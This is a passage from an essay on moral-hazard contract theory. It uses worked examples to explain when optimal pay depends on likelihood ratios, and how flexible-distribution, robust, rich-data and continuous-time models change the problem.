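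Computation is also a good way to expose false theorems. Solving one Cauchy example and finding two positive multipliers refuted Ke's claim that one no-jump term is always enough.

A solver is less helpful for questions about contracts in general. In the earlier example with a shortcut, changing a single cost changed how pay varied with output. Solving for many values of that cost would reveal the pattern only for the example's output probabilities and preferences. A firm usually knows its own probabilities only roughly, so it would benefit more from a theorem about when pay should fall with output than from an exact contract based on one guess at those probabilities.

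A solver can also return an answer when no optimal contract exists. One example is the earlier problem with Cauchy noise, a risk-neutral agent and two actions. On a grid, the solver reports as optimal a contract that pays only at a single output near 3.30. Halving the grid spacing roughly doubles that wage, which grows without limit as the grid becomes finer, so someone who looked at only one grid would have no reason to suspect a problem.

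## Does the difficulty disappear under different assumptions?

In the standard problem, the agent chooses a single level of effort and acts once. The principal knows the distribution of the noise and sees one output. Economists have changed each of these assumptions, and several of the resulting models have simple solutions that do not need the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP).

### An agent who can choose any distribution

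In the model of Georgiadis and colleagues, the agent can choose any distribution of output on a bounded set. They assume that the cost of a distribution, C, is smooth and that a better distribution, in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, never costs less. They can also take C to be convex, because the agent can randomize. In the earlier example, no contract could induce an effort strictly between 0 and 0.5, but an agent who randomizes between those two efforts can produce any chance of success between the chances they give.

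Suppose there are finitely many outputs, and let Cᵢ be the derivative of the cost with respect to the probability of output i. If the agent moves a small probability ε from output i to output j, his expected utility from pay changes by ε(vⱼ − vᵢ) and his cost changes by ε(Cⱼ − Cᵢ). When both outputs have positive probability, he can move probability in either direction, so he is content only if

vⱼ − vᵢ = Cⱼ − Cᵢ.

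The agent's utility from pay at each output that can occur equals a constant m plus the marginal cost of raising that output's probability. It can be less than this sum at outputs that cannot occur.

This condition is also sufficient. The agent's expected utility from pay is linear in the probabilities and his cost is convex, so if he cannot gain from a small change, he cannot gain from any larger one. The principal then has only m left to choose. If the wage floor binds, m is the lowest value that keeps every wage at or above the floor. If there is no wage floor but the agent has an outside option, the participation constraint determines m.

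This contract does not depend on likelihood ratios. When an agent can move probability between any two outputs, some small deviations make any given output more likely and others make it less likely, so no output is evidence of good behavior in general.

Pay rises with output for a simpler reason, which does not require a smooth cost function. If a lower output paid more than a higher one, the agent could earn more by moving probability from the higher output to the lower one, and the worse distribution would cost him no more. He would therefore never choose a distribution that includes the higher output.

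In the earlier three-output example, high effort gave probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 at a cost of 1, and the best wages were 0.25, 9 and 0.25. Now let the agent choose any probabilities, at a cost of (average output − 1)². The high-effort probabilities give an average output of 2, so they still cost 1. The marginal cost of probability at output y is 2(y − 1), so utility from pay must be 0, 2 and 4, which requires wages of 0, 4 and 16. The agent gets his reservation utility of 1, and the expected wage is 5.6, close to the earlier 5.5. If the principal offered the old wages instead, the agent would produce 2 units every time and be paid 9.

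In this example, the principal would probably not want the intended distribution, because she could ask for exactly 2 units every time and pay 4, which is what she would pay if she could observe effort. Average output would be unchanged, and the agent would bear no risk.

The hard part of the problem thus moves from the contract to the choice of distribution. Georgiadis and colleagues show that the principal's best distribution uses only outputs that maximize

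y − w(y) − κ(y),

where κ(y) is the increase in the expected wage that comes from having to adjust the whole schedule when y becomes slightly more likely. This often leaves only one or two outputs. In one of their examples, output lies between 0 and 1, the agent has square-root utility, and the cost is half the square of average effort. If producing y takes effort √y, the principal induces an output of 1 with probability 0.58 and an output of 0 otherwise, and pays 1/3 for success. If it takes effort y, she asks for an output of 0.63 every time. The price of the simple contract is that luck, which created the original problem, is now something the agent chooses.

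The approach extends to agents who also privately know their own productivity. Such an agent can take a contract meant for another type and then choose a different distribution from the one it was designed to induce. Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2025), in *Who and How?*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for ruling out all these double deviations, with either an outside option or a wage floor. For each type of agent, marginal cost again determines pay up to a constant. Liu (2025), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection*, studies two types of risk-neutral agent and finds when the principal can offer both the same contract. Otherwise, the principal discourages the less productive type from some high outputs or the more productive type from some low ones.

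### A principal who does not know the noise

Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise*, keep output equal to effort plus noise, y = a + e, but let the agent see the shock e before choosing effort. Both parties are risk neutral and the wage cannot be negative. The principal knows only that the shock averages zero and is never below −L. She judges each contract by her expected profit under the worst distribution that fits those facts.

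A linear contract, w(y) = α(y + L), protects her completely. Whatever shock the agent sees, an extra unit of effort earns him α, so he chooses the effort a at which c′(a) = α. The principal's profit is then

(1 − α)(a + e) − αL.

The shock affects the principal's profit only through the term (1 − α)e, which has mean zero under every distribution she considers possible. Her expected profit is therefore the same whether the noise distribution has one peak or two, and she does not need to know anything about likelihood ratios.

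Linear contracts are nevertheless never optimal in this model, because they pay the agent more than necessary when the shock is at its lowest. The principal can lower pay at outputs that the agent should never produce, as long as he does not start to produce them. One of the best contracts is

w(y) = max{c′(a)(y + L) + c(a) − a c′(a), 0},

which is flat at first and then linear. It guarantees her a − c(a) − L c′(a), and she chooses a to make this as large as possible.

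Suppose that effort costs a²/2 over the relevant range and L = 0.2. The best contract pays 80 percent of any output above 0.2, induces an effort of 0.8 and guarantees a profit of 0.32. The best linear contract pays 40 percent of the amount by which output exceeds −0.2 and guarantees half as much profit. A distant deviation still binds under the best contract, since an agent who sees the lowest shock is indifferent between an effort of 0.8 and none. But this deviation is easy to find because the agent faces no uncertainty when he chooses his effort.

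To prove that no other contract guarantees more, Carroll and Meng find a distribution for which this contract would be best even if the principal knew the distribution. It is an exponential distribution starting at −L, and its hazard rate is constant, so the principal wants the same effort after every shock. This worst case is log-concave, so ruling out heavy tails or a second hump would not let the principal guarantee herself more profit.

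The result depends on the bounds on the shocks. If shocks also have a known upper limit, the best contract induces more effort after larger shocks and is no longer linear above a cutoff. If they have no lower limit, the principal cannot guarantee herself any positive profit, so the theorem does not help with Student-t noise. Carroll and Meng admit that their argument for constant effort seems to need a very particular combination of assumptions.

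The timing of the shock matters more than the principal's ignorance. Suppose she wants an effort of a₀ after every shock. A risk-averse agent who has seen e will choose a₀ only if

v′(a₀ + e) = c′(a₀).

This must hold at every e, so utility from pay must be linear in output, with slope c′(a₀), whatever the distribution of the noise. As with the flexible agent, each output has its own incentive condition, and together these conditions leave the principal only a constant to choose. Edmans and Gabaix develop this idea for agents with general risk preferences, without using the first-order approach. They take the intended effort as given, while Carroll and Meng wanted to explain why a principal would want that effort to be constant.

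In Carroll's earlier model, *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015), the principal does not know what the agent can do. She knows of some actions he can take, but he may also have others, with any distribution of output and any cost. Suppose she pays a share α of output, and the best known action gives the agent an expected payoff of U₀. Whatever he actually does must give him at least U₀ in expected pay, so expected output is at least U₀/α and the principal keeps at least

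(1 − α)U₀/α.

For example, if the only known action costs 0.25 and yields an average output of 1, a share of one half gives U₀ = 0.25 and guarantees the principal 0.25. Carroll and Meng explain that a linear contract works there because it ties the principal's payoff to the agent's. In their own model, it works because it makes the principal's payoff linear in the shock.

### A principal with plenty of data

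Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, let the principal see many signals about a single choice of action, such as all the student reviews of one course. The agent is risk averse and has finitely many actions, and wages have a lower bound. Given the action, the signals are independent draws from the same distribution. Different actions must produce different distributions, no signal may rule out any action, and the likelihood ratios must have finite moments of every order. The paper does not assume MLRP, and the actions need no natural order. Cauchy noise qualifies because its likelihood ratios are bounded.

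As the number of signals n grows, the principal's expected cost approaches the first best. If the lowest wage is low enough for the participation constraint to bind, the gap shrinks roughly like exp(−Kn), where K is the smallest value of

∫ f(y|a) log[f(y|a)/f(y|a₀)] dy

among the actions a that cost the agent less than the intended action a₀. This integral, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easy it is to tell the two actions apart. No contract can make the gap shrink at a faster exponential rate, and a contract with only two wage levels achieves it.

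Heavy tails slow this process but do not stop it. If the hardest deviation to detect is one unit less effort, each additional signal eventually reduces the gap by about 39 percent under normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and by about 20 percent under Cauchy noise with a scale of 1.

The two-wage contract is a statistical test. The principal averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio over all the signals and pays the higher wage if the average is above a cutoff. If the agent has several easier actions, he must pass a separate test against each one. It therefore does not matter if the ranking of outputs differs between deviations, which made the original problem hard.

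The cutoff should be lenient because the principal must compensate the agent for the risk that he works and still fails the test. If an agent who shirks sometimes passes, the principal only has to make the penalty for failure somewhat larger, which costs her little when agents who work very rarely fail.

In the three-output example, suppose the principal sees 25 independent outputs instead of one, all from the same choice of effort. Output 2 has a probability of 0.6 under high effort and 0.2 under low effort, and the other two outputs are equally strong evidence of low effort. The principal therefore only needs to count how often output 2 occurs. The first-best wage is 4.

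| Contract | Chance of failing after high effort | Chance of passing after low effort | Expected wage above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility from pay linear in the count | n/a | n/a | 0.06 |
| Higher wage if the count is at least 10 | 1.3% | 1.7% | 0.014 |
| Higher wage if the count is at least 6 | 0.005% | 38% | 0.00014 |

The lenient contract pays about 4 if the agent passes and 0.14 if he fails. With a single output, the expected wage was 1.5 above the first best. More data make the exact shape of the contract much less important, but they do not make pay rise with output, since an output of 3 instead of 2 still counts against the agent.

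Frick and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem gives no result for any fixed amount of data. It also assumes that the agent has finitely many actions. If effort is continuous, the agent can always reduce it by an amount too small for the principal to detect reliably. In a model with continuous effort, *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) finds that the gap under two-wage contracts shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). With a hundred times as much data, the gap would still be more than a twentieth of its original size.

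### An agent who works over time

In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987) let the agent adjust his effort continuously as results come in. Output follows a Brownian motion, a path made up of many tiny independent shocks, and effort determines its drift, or average rate of increase. The agent is paid once, at the end. His effort has a monetary cost, and his utility is exponential, −exp(−r × net pay), where r measures his risk aversion. The best contract is then linear in final output.

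To see why, suppose output rises or falls by one unit each day, and effort raises the chance that it rises. By the last day, the agent's earlier results have already added a fixed amount to his pay. With exponential utility, that amount multiplies his utility by a constant, so it does not change his choices. The best reward for an increase is therefore the same whatever happened before, and the same argument applies to every earlier day. Total pay is a base amount plus a fixed reward for each day on which output rose, which makes it linear in final output. As the steps become smaller and more frequent, the path of output approaches a Brownian motion.

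The principal can therefore find the best contract by considering only linear ones. Suppose the agent gets a share β of final output, a constant effort a costs ka²/2, and final output has variance σ². He chooses a = β/k, and his risk costs the principal rβ²σ²/2. The best share is

β = 1/(1 + rkσ²).

If r, k and σ² are all 1, the agent gets half of output.

A single cutoff, like the one in Mirrlees's near-perfect punishment scheme, works badly here because the agent can see how he is doing and can stop working once he is safely above the cutoff. Holmstrom (2018) makes this point in his Nobel lecture slides and says that a linear contract avoids such gaming by keeping incentives constant. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute their result partly to the agent's many possible strategies, which let him exploit any complicated contract.

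This model requires more assumptions than the others. Edmans and Gabaix, in *A Primer on Tractable Incentive Contracts*, list exponential utility, a monetary cost of effort, normal noise and continuous time. Normal noise is log-concave, so the model rules out the kind of noise that violates MLRP. In the version with daily steps, each day has only two possible results, and the higher one is always better evidence of effort. If each day's output had Cauchy noise instead, exponential utility would still let the principal treat the days separately, but spreading the work over time would not make the problem easier. The principal would have to solve the original problem for a single day and then add up the daily wages.

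### Is this still the same problem?

All these models are open to the objection that they address a different problem. Suppose a firm sees one result a year and knows that luck has heavy tails, and its manager controls only how hard he works, without knowing what his luck will be. None of the four theorems gives that firm its best contract. Georgiadis and colleagues acknowledge that their tools do not apply to most versions of Holmstrom's 1979 model. Their argument requires an agent who can move a little probability from one output to another without changing the rest, so it does not cover an agent who can only shift the whole distribution.

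The usual reply is that the one-dimensional effort model is the artificial one. The 2022 draft by Georgiadis and colleagues cites evidence that real agents shape the distribution of their results in other ways. Mutual fund managers change the riskiness of their portfolios in response to incentives, chief executives who receive stock options take on more debt, and salespeople shift sales between pay periods. In his slides, Holmstrom describes the basic model's contracts as too sensitive to information and says the model is of limited use for predicting the shape of pay. The three-output example supports this criticism, because its wages stop working once the agent can choose his own distribution.

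The reply is persuasive for jobs in which agents can choose risk or timing. But the evidence shows only that agents have some control over the distribution of their results, and assuming complete control is as extreme as assuming none. For example, a manager may choose among many projects but cannot control whether the market crashes.

*Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) studies a more realistic model, in which the agent can choose any distribution over true results but the principal sees only a signal of the result. Only part of the difficulty remains. The agent's problem is still convex, so distant deviations do not matter. But the condition on pay now applies to the agent's expected utility after each true result, and many wage schedules can give the same expected utilities. Likelihood ratios matter again because the principal chooses the cheapest of these schedules.

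For example, suppose that a project's true value is 0 or 1, the agent chooses the probability p of a 1, and the principal sees the value plus Cauchy noise with a scale of 1 and density h. If the wage floor does not bind, the best wage for a reading s satisfies

1/u′(w(s)) = λ + μ[h(s − 1) − h(s)] / [p h(s − 1) + (1 − p) h(s)].

For any risk-averse agent and any p strictly between 0 and 1, pay is highest at a reading of about 1.6 and falls beyond it. Flexibility thus removes the need to search for distant deviations, but its guarantee that pay rises with measured output holds only if the principal can see the result without noise.
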